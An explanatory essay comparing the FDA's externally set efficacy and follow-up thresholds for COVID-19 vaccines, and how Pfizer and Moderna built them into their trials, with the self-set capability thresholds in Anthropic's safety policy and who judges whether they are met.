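# Externally Set Evidence Thresholds in Emergency Drug Approval and Self-Set Bars in AI Safety

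## What is an evidence threshold, and who can set it?

An evidence threshold, or bar, is a stated level of evidence that someone must reach before releasing a product or before others accept a claim. Drug regulators use such bars to decide which medicines companies may sell. Companies that build advanced AI have written their own bars to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The two kinds of bar differ in wording and in how much evidence they require, but they differ most in who writes them and who decides whether a product has met them.

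On June 30, 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which drugs and vaccines may be sold, published guidance for companies developing COVID-19 vaccines. *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better, FDA says* (Fox, 2020), a CNN article from that evening, reported that a new vaccine would have to work at least 50% better than a placebo. No large trial had yet produced results. Companies planning such trials knew the threshold in advance, but they had not chosen it and would not decide whether their vaccines met it.

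On November 10, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, told US securities regulators in its stock-market listing papers that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold concerns AI speeding up AI research so much that capabilities improve at double the earlier pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it "made a determination that we have met this threshold." Anthropic had not observed the doubling in its current models, so it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, without specifying which ones. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, could publish an opinion but could not make the determination. Five days before Anthropic's disclosure, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already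 crossed the threshold, though according to Zinner most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

Anthropic did rule against itself here, in the sense that meeting this threshold should bring more safeguards and scrutiny. So a self-set bar, meaning one that the party it binds has written, interprets and can change, is not necessarily lenient. But Anthropic's bar lacks an external arbiter, a party other than the developer that can decide whether the evidence is enough and enforce that decision.

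### How a vaccine gets onto the US market

The sponsor, the company or body that runs a drug trial and applies for approval, tests a new vaccine in stages. FDA's June guidance, *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), describes early studies that typically give each candidate vaccine to 10 to 100 people, then studies in hundreds, then trials with many thousands. In the large final trial, called phase 3, researchers randomly assign volunteers to get the vaccine or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the staff who deal with them know who got which. The researchers then count how many people in each group fall ill. If 100 people in the placebo group catch COVID-19 and 40 do in a vaccine group of the same size, the vaccine has prevented 60 of the 100 cases expected without it, so its efficacy is 60%.

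To win ordinary approval, called licensure for vaccines, a sponsor must demonstrate safety through "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" and effectiveness through "substantial evidence." Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote those phrases to show how much less the law requires in an emergency. Licensure also covers manufacturing, including batch records and factory inspections. The safety data for a preventive vaccine typically come from at least 3,000 people who received the dose and schedule the sponsor wants to sell.

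The emergency route is the emergency use authorization (EUA), by which the FDA permits the use of a product it has not approved. The agency cannot open this route alone. As FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) explains, the secretary of homeland security, defense or health must first determine that an emergency exists, and the health secretary must then declare that the circumstances warrant EUAs. After that the FDA has to reach three conclusions about the product itself:

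1. It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against the serious or life-threatening disease in question.
2. Its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
3. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The first condition is a low bar. In its slides on the subject, the FDA calls it a lower level of evidence than the effectiveness standard for approvals. The law does not require a controlled trial. Under the fuller wording given in LeBoeuf's *Emergency Use Authorizations* (2021), the FDA weighs the totality of the scientific evidence, including data from well-controlled trials "if available."

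Read literally, that would let the FDA authorize a vaccine on much less than a phase 3 trial, but the agency chose not to read it that way. In October 2020, Fink (2020) told the FDA's outside advisers in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* that a vaccine meant for millions of people, many of them healthy, would need at least one well-designed phase 3 trial. Fink based this on the second condition, arguing that without such a trial the agency could not conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks.

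### What AI developers write for themselves

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. A safety framework is such a company's published policy on severe risks, for instance that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic describes its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

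Each framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's covers models that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A threshold must be paired with a sufficiency criterion, which is the test for whether evidence or safeguards are good enough to proceed. Anthropic's policy repeatedly uses the criterion of a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this criterion to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following all such recommendations on its own. It does promise to explain, in a risk report every three to six months, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is similar to the second condition for an EUA, except that the developer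 itself weighs the benefits against the risks.

A vaccine sponsor needs permission to proceed, and can't get it without enough data to clear the bar. An AI developer, by contrast, usually has an easier time if its model stays below a capability threshold. Too little data can make the model look less capable than it is and so let the developer carry on. Whether that happens depends on how strictly someone applies the sufficiency criterion.

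### Four jobs

An evidence threshold involves four tasks: writing the threshold, measuring the product against it, judging the result, and enforcing the judgment. One party can do all four. The table compares who does each task for a COVID-19 vaccine and for a new Anthropic model, based on version 3.4 of the company's policy, in effect since July 2026.

| Job | COVID-19 vaccine in the US | New model at Anthropic |
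|---|---|---|
| Writing the bar | Congress, in the statute; the FDA, in guidance | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them |
| Measuring against it | The sponsor, with FDA review along the way | Company staff, with outside testers "as appropriate" |
| Judging the result | The FDA, with advice from outside scientists | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
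| Enforcing the judgment | The FDA, which can withhold permission to sell | The same two executives, with the board in some cases |

Vaccine makers tested their own vaccines (second row). The FDA told sponsors to submit summaries at each milestone and get its agreement before moving to the next phase, and it recommended an independent board to watch for safety problems during the trial. But the company with the most to gain still ran the trial. An AI developer that tests its own models is, in this respect, doing what drug companies routinely do. The two fields differ in the last two rows.

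The first row is also a simplification. Congress wrote the broad standards, and the 50% figure appeared only in FDA guidance, every page of which carries the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations." A sponsor could propose any other approach that met the statute. Presumably few would have wanted to, because the agency that had written the recommendation would also rule on the application. The advisory committee that the FDA (2020) convened that October could discuss what further studies vaccines needed, but it could not make the ruling. A sponsor could not ignore the ruling, because it needed the government's permission to put the product on the market.

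At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who looks after the policy, make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any plans that follow from it. The officer also settles questions of interpretation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily learn of the decision afterward. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees with the power to elect a majority of the directors. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

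The trust is the closest thing to an external arbiter in this arrangement. Its members have no financial stake in a release, and directors who ignored them could lose their seats. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and its influence on most releases is indirect.

Outside reviewers are further removed from the company but have less power. Anthropic's policy requires it to get an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's own judgments. A model counts as highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automated AI research, so whether a review is required depends on the company's verdict on its own threshold. Anthropic can also invite a review voluntarily, and METR's autumn review preceded the November determination. The reviewer publishes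 comments but cannot block anything, and readers cannot always check those comments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

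### External, announced, specific

People tend to conflate three properties of a bar. It is *external* if someone other than the developer sets it. It is *announced* if it is public before the data come in, so that nobody can fit the bar to the result. It is *specific* if two competent people looking at the same data would agree on whether the product had cleared it. The 50% rule had all three properties, so it is a poor example for distinguishing them.

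The legal test for an emergency use authorization (EUA) is a better example of an evidence threshold. It is both external and announced, because Congress enacted it well before COVID-19. But it is not very specific. It requires that it be reasonable to believe a product "may be effective," and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same small trial meets that standard.

The FDA set a minimum efficacy figure that the statute lacked, and it could also withdraw that figure. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* described the agency as setting a precedent by naming an efficacy figure for a product approval. Pink Sheet later reported that updated guidance had dropped the 50% minimum and called for "appropriately justified" estimates instead. Later sponsors still had to satisfy the FDA, but without a numeric minimum to aim for.

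Anthropic's threshold for automated research is public. Unlike the emergency drug standard, "may be effective," it is also quantitative and set by the company itself. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one, and gives an example. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years in one would mean 9 × 9 = 81 times.

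Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. So when AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, the finding did not by itself show that the company had crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in August that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, working from figures in the private version of the same report, got 1.97, as Zinner recounts. Both statements can be true, and when the estimate is this close to 2, the outcome depends on who judges it and how they treat the uncertainty.

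Other parts of the policy do not use such a calculation. The weapons threshold depends on what counts as helping someone "significantly," and Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Announcing a threshold early also does less good if whoever set it can revise it while the results are coming in. Anthropic reported in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that it had updated two thresholds since its previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new wording may well be better, and Anthropic (2026) posts each version of the policy with the changes marked, so anyone can compare them. The FDA also revised its guidance, but it was not seeking approval for a vaccine of its own.

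## What did the FDA fix in advance for COVID-19 vaccines, and why those numbers?

In June 2020 the FDA published guidance telling sponsors how well a COVID-19 vaccine would have to work to be licensed. In October it published guidance on what evidence it would want before granting an emergency use authorization (EUA), the faster route.

### The June guidance

FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, reprints the June guidance in full. In this nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommended that a trial's point estimate of efficacy, the single best guess, be at least 50% against placebo. The lower bound of the confidence interval, the smallest effect still reasonably compatible with the data, was to be above 30%. Sponsors could seek an early result through an interim analysis, a planned look at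 the data before the trial is complete, but the same criterion applied.

The FDA was less strict about what the vaccine should prevent. A sponsor could choose confirmed infection or confirmed illness as its primary endpoint, the outcome that determines whether a trial succeeds. The agency suggested defining a case as a positive laboratory test plus at least one of eleven symptoms, and asked sponsors to use that definition for either the primary or a secondary endpoint so that people could compare vaccines across trials. It also wanted sponsors to track severe COVID-19, at least as a secondary endpoint.

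For safety, the FDA kept its usual minimum of 3,000 vaccinated people, which is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a vaccine harmed one person in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of giving it to 3,000 people without a single case (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The FDA expected the efficacy trials to be big enough to supply an acceptable safety database, and it planned to keep monitoring for rarer reactions once the public was getting the vaccine.

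### How many cases it takes to pass

Written with attack rates, meaning the share of each group who fall ill, the formula for vaccine efficacy is:

efficacy = 1 − (attack rate with vaccine ÷ attack rate with placebo)

When the two groups are the same size, efficacy depends only on the case counts. If 150 volunteers fall ill, 50 who had the vaccine and 100 who had the placebo, efficacy is 1 − 50/100, or 50%.

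The 50% is a share of the cases that would have occurred without the vaccine, not of the people vaccinated. On Biostatistics' *Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020) points out that the FDA confused the two in its own announcement, which described a vaccine that would prevent disease or reduce its severity "in at least 50% of people who are vaccinated." If 100 of the 15,000 people in a placebo group fell ill, more than 99% of that group would have stayed well without the vaccine.

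The point estimate is a poor test by itself because one case against two gives 50%, just as 50 against 100 does. The lower bound accounts for the number of cases. A standard way to calculate it is to take the natural logarithm of the case ratio, whose standard error is the square root of (1/vaccine cases + 1/placebo cases), and add 1.96 standard errors. For 50 cases against 100, the standard error is 0.173 and the upper end of the ratio is 0.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.173) = 0.702, so the lower bound on efficacy is 1 − 0.702, or 29.8%. The table applies the same method to other results.

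| Cases, vaccine v. placebo | Estimated efficacy | Lower bound (95%) | Clears both figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v. 2 | 50.0% | −451% | No |
| 18 v. 42 | 57.1% | 25.6% | No |
| 17 v. 43 | 60.5% | 30.7% | Yes |
| 50 v. 100 | 50.0% | 29.8% | Borderline |
| 100 v. 200 | 50.0% | 36.4% | Yes |

*COVID-19 vaccine trials should seek worthwhile efficacy* (Krause, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) gives 50 cases in the vaccine group against 100 in the placebo group as an example of a result that would just satisfy both criteria. Whether it does depends on the method. An exact binomial interval (Clopper–Pearson) puts the lower bound at 29.1%, just under the required 30%. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* (Fleming, Krause and colleagues, 2021) uses hazard ratios, which also take account of when people fell ill, and its lower bound for 150 cases works out at 30.3%. When results are this close, a sponsor's choice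 of formula could determine whether it passes, which is a good reason to settle the formula before seeing the data.

The two conditions are therefore about equally hard to meet at around 150 cases. The 50% estimate is harder to meet with more cases than that, and the 30% lower bound is harder with fewer. A company with only 60 cases needed an estimate a little above 60% to meet the lower bound, or about 64% by the exact method.

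Repeated looks at the data raise the bar further, because each look gives a mediocre vaccine another chance to pass by luck. The FDA therefore wanted sponsors to adjust the confidence interval for the number of analyses, which the table does not do. For example, in a trial that Krause and colleagues were helping the World Health Organization (WHO) plan, a vaccine would succeed after about 40 placebo cases only if the vaccine group had 10 or fewer, an efficacy of at least 75%. The required efficacy fell to 57% at 70 placebo cases, where the limit was 30 vaccine cases, and to 50% at 100 placebo cases.

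### Why a weak vaccine could be worse than none

Researchers often test only whether a treatment works at all, which means checking that the lower bound on its effect is above zero. Krause and colleagues argued in the Lancet that this was not enough in a pandemic. They feared that political and economic pressure would lead governments to roll out a vaccine that cut cases by only 10 to 20%. In October, Fink gave the FDA's advisers much the same argument. Krause worked in the agency's vaccines office, so the overlap is unsurprising, but the article was not an FDA statement.

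One worry was that vaccination might create a false sense of security, leading vaccinated people to take fewer precautions and officials to drop other measures too soon. If a person's risk rises in proportion to their contacts, increasing those contacts by about 18% would cancel the benefit of a vaccine that prevents 15% of cases. With a 50% effective vaccine, they would have to double their contacts to cancel the benefit.

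A weak vaccine could also make better ones harder to test. Once an effective vaccine is available, it may be unethical to give volunteers a placebo, so researchers may have to compare the next vaccine with the first. The difference between two vaccines is usually smaller than the difference between a good vaccine and a placebo, so the trial has to be larger or longer. Fleming and colleagues estimated that such trials often need two to three times as many person-years of follow-up as placebo trials.

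Those later comparisons bring a subtler problem, known as bio-creep. The sponsor of a later vaccine usually runs a non-inferiority trial to show that its product is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. The FDA's June margin was a lower bound above −10% for relative efficacy, so the data had to rule out at least 10% more cases with the new vaccine than with the old one.

Suppose the first vaccine is 15% effective, so 85 cases occur for every 100 with a placebo. With a second vaccine at the edge of the margin, 93.5 cases occur. With a third at the edge of the margin when compared with the second, about 103 occur, which is worse than no vaccine. If the first vaccine is 50% effective, the third still has an efficacy of 39.5%, with 60.5 cases. These are worst cases, because a vaccine right at the edge would seldom pass. Still, a strong first vaccine leaves more room for such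 losses in efficacy than a weak one, which leaves hardly any.

In 2021, when much better vaccines were available, Fleming and colleagues proposed far looser margins, including one based on the FDA's 30% figure. Against a vaccine that had shown 95% efficacy in a trial with 175 cases, that margin would allow a new vaccine almost ten times as many cases as the first. If its 95% efficacy held up, the first vaccine would leave so few cases that a new one at the edge of the margin would still prevent about half of all cases.

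Fink's last argument was that without a strict enough criterion, a weak vaccine is more likely to get through as more candidates reach phase 3. In a trial with 150 cases, a vaccine with a true efficacy of 20% would pass about a quarter of the time if it only had to show efficacy above zero. With ten such vaccines, the chance that at least one would pass is about 94%. Under the FDA's two figures, each would pass about 0.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten would pass is about 2%.

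### Why 50%?

These arguments justify a bar well above zero, but not 50% specifically. A week after the guidance came out, Peter Marks, who directed the FDA center responsible for vaccines, said, "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No" (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). The agency chose the figure it felt it could tolerate. Marks argued that with a bar much below 50%, the lower bound would start to admit vaccines with very little efficacy. With a bar at 70 or 80%, there might be no vaccine until enough people had caught the virus to reach herd immunity, the point at which too few people remain susceptible for the disease to keep spreading.

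WHO proposed the 50% figure before the FDA did. In its April 2020 target product profile for developers and funders, WHO (2020) set a preferred efficacy of at least 70% and a minimum of clear efficacy, "ideally with ~50% point estimate." It gave no figure for the lower bound, saying only that this could be lower. By August, Krause and colleagues were describing the 30% lower bound as a WHO recommendation too. Two years later, once good vaccines existed, WHO (2022) preferred an efficacy of about 70% against symptomatic disease, with a lower bound of at least 50%.

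National Press Foundation's *FDA Vows to Maintain Standards for COVID Vaccine* quotes Marks as saying that critics had "roundly roasted" the 50% figure from both sides. Some thought it too demanding, because even a weaker vaccine could help some people. The malaria vaccine RTS,S is a precedent for that view. It cuts severe disease by only about a third, but National Geographic reported that health officials were still considering it for hard-hit areas because malaria kills so many young children.

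More of the public criticism was that the 50% bar was too low. Gregory Poland, who directs vaccine research at the Mayo Clinic, told Reuters, in remarks carried by KFF Health News, that he did not consider 50% a high bar. Peter Hotez, a vaccine expert at Baylor College of Medicine, called it low and thought developers should ultimately aim for 70 to 75%, according to On Biostatistics.

Others objected that a 50% effective vaccine would not produce herd immunity even if 90% of people took it. Under the simplest model, they were right. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, a common estimate at the time, then 1 − 1/2.5 = 60% of people must be immune. Giving 90% of people a vaccine that blocks half of infections protects only 45%. But Marks's own plan for getting rid of the virus, a 70% effective vaccine taken by at least 70% of the population, would also fall short at the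 minimum uptake, protecting 49%. Past infections or other measures would have had to make up the rest.

The objection is also wrong about the bar's purpose. The FDA had to decide whether people would be better off with a given vaccine than without it, and a vaccine can meet that standard without ending a pandemic. Marks called the figure a "basement" and noted that flu vaccines are only about 50% effective in a good year. With a 70% minimum, the FDA would have had to reject a 60% effective vaccine while people were dying and nothing better was available.

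### Fifty percent of what?

A better criticism was that the endpoint included mild illness. Under the suggested case definition, a positive test and a runny nose were enough to count as a case of COVID-19. Doshi (2020) raised this objection in slides for the FDA's advisory committee, and added that the phase 3 trials would not show definitively whether vaccines prevented hospitalization or death.

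Several committee members agreed when they met on October 22. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Michael Kurilla, an official at the National Institutes of Health, did not think that halving symptomatic disease was "worthy of an EUA" if vaccinated people could still be infectious. He saw halving the progression to serious disease in high-risk groups differently. So whether 50% was high enough depended on which outcome the trial measured, and the FDA had left that choice to the companies.

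Fink replied that the agency could not mandate a particular primary endpoint and was balancing information about severe disease against speed. Severe cases are much rarer, so if one case in ten were severe, a trial that needed 150 severe cases would have to wait for roughly 1,500 cases or recruit many more volunteers. Fink added that many vaccines work better against severe disease than against mild disease. That made the FDA's choice a reasonable bet, but it relied on an inference from other vaccines that these trials were not primarily designed to test.

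### What the October guidance added

The FDA issued the October guidance amid reports that the White House had blocked it (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020). The table compares the guidance with the emergency law and with the evidence the FDA wanted for an ordinary license.

| | EUA law | FDA's EUA guidance, October 2020 | FDA's expectations for a license |
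|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | All available evidence, with controlled trials "if available" | At least one well-designed phase 3 trial | Randomized, blinded, placebo-controlled efficacy trials |
| Efficacy | "May be effective" | At least 50%, lower bound above 30% | The same |
| Follow-up after last dose | No set period | Median of at least two months | At least six months for serious adverse events |
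| Vaccinated people in safety data | No set number | Well over 3,000, followed for at least one month | At least 3,000 |
| Severe cases in placebo group | No set number | Generally five or more | No set number |

The FDA wanted as much evidence of efficacy for an emergency authorization as for a license. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) called for a trial that demonstrated safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner." Like Fink, two other FDA officials, Krause and Gruber, justified the demand for strong evidence by weighing benefits against risks. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020), they argued that the agency could not find that balance favorable for a vaccine that might have only a modest benefit or too little safety data. The FDA limited its recommendations to vaccines and said that treatments for the sick might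 call for a quite different approach.

The FDA did relax its usual practice on follow-up time. A median of two months means that at least half of the participants have been followed for at least two months since their last dose. Krause and Gruber explained that adverse events plausibly linked to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves some time to notice and investigate them. Mezher (2020), in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*, reports that Marks gave as examples Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and inflammation of the spinal cord or the blood vessels. In trials this large, a two-month median would also very probably mean that at least 3,000 people had passed the two-month point.

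Efficacy was also a reason for the two months of follow-up. Some of the antibodies that appear soon after vaccination peak within two to four weeks, so a vaccine could look effective at first and then stop protecting people. Krause and Gruber thought two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection was more than very short-lived. They conceded that one could argue for a longer period, especially for vaccines based on technologies new to licensed products, and noted that a WHO draft called for three months.

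The FDA wanted to see how severe cases divided between the vaccine and placebo groups to check for enhanced respiratory disease, in which vaccination makes a later infection worse. A vaccine against RSV, another respiratory virus, had done this in the 1960s, and some experimental coronavirus vaccines had caused similar lung damage in animals. Five severe cases is a small number for this check but still useful, because if a vaccine had no effect on severe disease, the chance that the first five would all fall in the placebo group is 1 in 32. According to RAPS, Fink told the advisers that fewer might be enough if efficacy was exceptionally high and the vaccine group had no severe cases.

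The committee mainly objected that two months of follow-up might be too short. Stanley Perlman, a University of Iowa microbiologist, thought that some vaccine-related problems might appear only later, as immunity waned. Amanda Cohn of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was more worried about efficacy and suspected that a trial's first two months would overstate protection against mild disease. Pink Sheet reported that Marion Gruber, who ran the FDA's vaccines office, concluded from the meeting that if follow-up could not be longer, "by no means should it be shorter."

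## What did a fixed target change for the vaccine trials?

Pfizer and Moderna both opened their large trials on July 27, 2020, four weeks after the FDA published its June guidance. Pfizer had developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech. Both vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), and no regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before. The mRNA carries genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make a viral protein, which the immune system then learns to recognize.

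### From guidance to protocol

A protocol sets out how a trial will run. Pfizer's protocol and Moderna's *A Phase 3, Randomized, Stratified, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2020) both build the FDA's lower bound into the hypothesis under test. Each company tested whether the data ruled out an efficacy of 30% or less, rather than just zero efficacy.

Having to rule out 30% efficacy instead of zero roughly tripled the number of cases the trials needed. To have a 90% chance of success with a vaccine that is 60% effective, a trial needs about 53 cases to rule out zero efficacy and about 150 to rule out 30%. Moderna planned for 151 cases and Pfizer for 164.

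The companies then had to estimate how many volunteers would produce that many cases. Moderna settled on 30,000, assuming that 0.75% of the placebo group would fall ill within six months and that about 15% of participants would drop out of the main analysis. Pfizer settled on 43,998, assuming an illness rate of 1.3% a year and a loss of 20% of participants.

Both protocols also fixed when anyone could check for success before the end, and what efficacy the trial would have to show each time.

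| Analysis | Pfizer: total cases | Pfizer: efficacy needed (vaccine v. placebo cases) | Moderna: total cases | Moderna: efficacy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interim | 32 | 76.9% (6 v. 26) | 53 | 74.1% |
| Second interim | 62 | 68.1% (15 v. 47) | 106 | 56.5% |
| Third interim | 92 | 62.7% (25 v. 67) | none | none |
| Fourth interim | 120 | 58.8% (35 v. 85) | none | none |
| Final | 164 | 52.3% (53 v. 111) | 151 | 49.5% |

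As in the WHO trial plan, the earliest analyses had the strictest thresholds for success. Moderna allowed a 2.5% risk of a false success over the whole trial but used almost none of it at the first analysis, which required a result so strong that a 30% effective vaccine would produce it only once in 5,000 trials. Pfizer used a Bayesian method that started with a vague guess centered on 30% efficacy and updated it with the case counts. Pfizer would declare success if the probability that efficacy exceeded 30% was above 99.5% at an interim analysis or 98.6% at the end.

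Neither rule includes the FDA's 50% minimum for estimated efficacy. Pfizer's boundaries were all above 50%, but Moderna's final one was 49.5%, so Moderna's trial could have met its own rule and still missed the FDA's minimum. By Pfizer's calculations, a vaccine with a true efficacy of exactly 50% had only a 44% chance of success, compared with 87% for a 60% effective vaccine and 2% for a 30% effective one.

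The published guidance does not explain all of this. Moderna dated its first protocol June 15, two weeks before the guidance came out, and BioPharma Dive notes that the FDA typically discusses its approval standards with drugmakers whether or not it issues formal guidance. Moderna amended the protocol in August in response to FDA feedback, but the changes mostly concerned who could enroll. Publication let outsiders know the standard too, so they could compare it with the protocols when the companies released them that autumn.

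### Who could see the results

A company that watches its results come in can be tempted to stop when they happen to look good or to adjust the analysis. To guard against this, trials usually have a data monitoring board of outside experts who review the unblinded results, which show each person's group, while the company's trial staff do not see them. The board looks for signs of harm throughout the trial and checks efficacy at the planned interim analyses.

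At Pfizer, a small unblinded team (a statistician, programmers and a medical monitor) prepared data for the board. Another team prepared documents for regulators but could not see which group the COVID-19 cases came from until the board determined that the vaccine had met its efficacy boundary. Some staff at the trial sites also had to know who was getting the vaccine and who was getting the placebo, since the two looked different, but the protocol barred these staff from evaluating participants.

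Moderna's board received its figures from an independent statistician and reported to an oversight group. The group had three members with one vote each: Moderna and two US government bodies, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The group was to decide by consensus, but Moderna had the final say if the members could not agree.

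Pfizer also kept the final decision on its board's recommendations, and its protocol applied the efficacy boundaries "in a nonbinding way." So neither board was an external arbiter. But the boards did control who saw which results and when, which matters because a company that hasn't seen how cases split between the vaccine and placebo groups can't tailor the analysis to that split.

### The look that Pfizer skipped

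Pfizer's first interim analysis, at 32 cases, was the earliest in either trial. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, had said an early result could come by late October. Outside experts worried that 32 cases were too few to justify giving a vaccine to billions of people, even if the statistics were valid.

Pfizer never did the 32-case analysis. When it announced its first results on November 9, it disclosed that it had dropped that analysis after a discussion with the FDA. William Gruber, who led the company's clinical research on vaccines, said Pfizer had stopped testing participants' samples in late October and stored them during the talks. The company then planned to do its first analysis at 62 cases, but by the time the laboratory had tested the stored samples, there were 94.

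Waiting for more cases made the first result much more convincing, but it also meant changing a public plan in private at a politically charged moment. As a safeguard, nobody at Pfizer who agreed to the change was supposed to know how the cases were splitting between the vaccine and placebo groups. The change also made the plan more cautious.

An October result would not have got the vaccine to the public much sooner anyway, because the FDA required a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. To file by the presidential election on November 3, Pfizer would have needed to give half of its participants their second dose by about September 3. Because the doses were three weeks apart, those participants would have needed their first dose by about August 13, 17 days after the trial opened. BioPharma Dive reported that Pfizer had enrolled 36,576 people by October 6 and that about 28,000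 of them had received a second dose, many recently. On October 16, Bourla wrote in an open letter that the company expected to reach the safety milestone in the third week of November.

The rule was slightly flexible. Marks said in early October that a median of seven weeks instead of two months was "not going to be an issue." That difference would have brought a filing forward by less than two weeks.

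### From result to decision

Kresge and Griffin (2020) reported on November 9 that Pfizer's vaccine had prevented more than 90% of cases, and that the company still expected a key safety readout about a week later. With 94 cases, efficacy above 90% means at most eight were in the vaccine group. The protocol had no boundary for exactly 94 cases, and a spokesperson told Castaneda that Pfizer therefore compared the result with the boundary for 92, which was 62.7%. A statistician quoted in the same article thought the final figure could fall to 85% or even 80%, but it rose to 95%.

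A week later, NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reported 95 cases in Moderna's trial, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. Moderna's first interim analysis also had more cases than planned, 42 more, because infections were accumulating so quickly.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First result announced | November 9 | November 16 |
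| Final cases, vaccine v. placebo | 8 v. 162 | 11 v. 185 |
| Final efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3–97.6%) | 94.1% (89.3–96.8%) |
| Application for an EUA | November 20 | November 30 |
| Advisory committee meeting | December 10 | December 17 |
| FDA authorization | December 11 | December 18 |

Pfizer's vaccine group could have had more than six times as many cases and still passed. Both vaccines would also have cleared a 70% bar, even at the lower bounds of their efficacy estimates. People had argued all summer about whether to set the bar at 50% or 70%, but the choice made no difference to either decision.

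The two-month rule affected when Pfizer filed. The company had its efficacy result on November 9 and filed 11 days later, once the 37,706 people who had enrolled by October 9 reached a median of two months of follow-up.

### The agency explains itself in public

The FDA's advisory committee met in public three times, first on October 22 to discuss the standards and then in December to discuss each vaccine. The FDA also posted the company briefing documents for the December meetings, so anyone could read what the companies had told the committee. The committee voted 17 to 4 for Pfizer's vaccine and 20 to 0 for Moderna's, with one abstention in each vote.

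The October meeting was the more revealing because the agency had to defend its choices before any results were in. Mezher (2020), in *FDA’s COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions as first readouts loom*, reports that Krause answered the complaint about counting mild illness by telling members that no known vaccine worked against mild disease without working better against severe disease. That claim was useful because the trials could test it, and their results supported it, or at least did not contradict it. In Pfizer's trial, 9 of the 10 severe cases after the first dose were in the placebo group, and ContagionLive reports 30 severe cases on placebo in Moderna's trial and none on the vaccine. Efficacy against all illness was near 95%, which left little room to do better against severe illness, so the results can't show that protection was stronger there.

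Pfizer and Janssen also disagreed at the meeting about what to do with the placebo group. For ethical reasons, Pfizer wanted to offer its vaccine to those volunteers if the FDA authorized it. Janssen, whose trial had started two months later, warned that this could ruin the long-term data. Krause pointed out that trial volunteers had not been promised early access, and that many would be behind higher-risk people in the queue anyway.

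But the committee's objections in October came too late for the two most important trials. Marion Gruber said the FDA would consider other endpoints for new trials, but that changing them might be difficult for companies already in phase 3. If the FDA had held the meeting in June, before the trials started, it could have acted on the advice.

### Two vaccines near the line

CureVac, another German company, tested its own mRNA vaccine on about 40,000 people in Europe and Latin America. On June 16, 2021, it announced an interim efficacy of 47%. The final estimate, two weeks later, was 48%, with a lower bound of 31%. It was based on 83 cases in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group, adjusted for differences in follow-up. The vaccine therefore met the FDA's threshold for the lower bound but not its threshold for the estimate.

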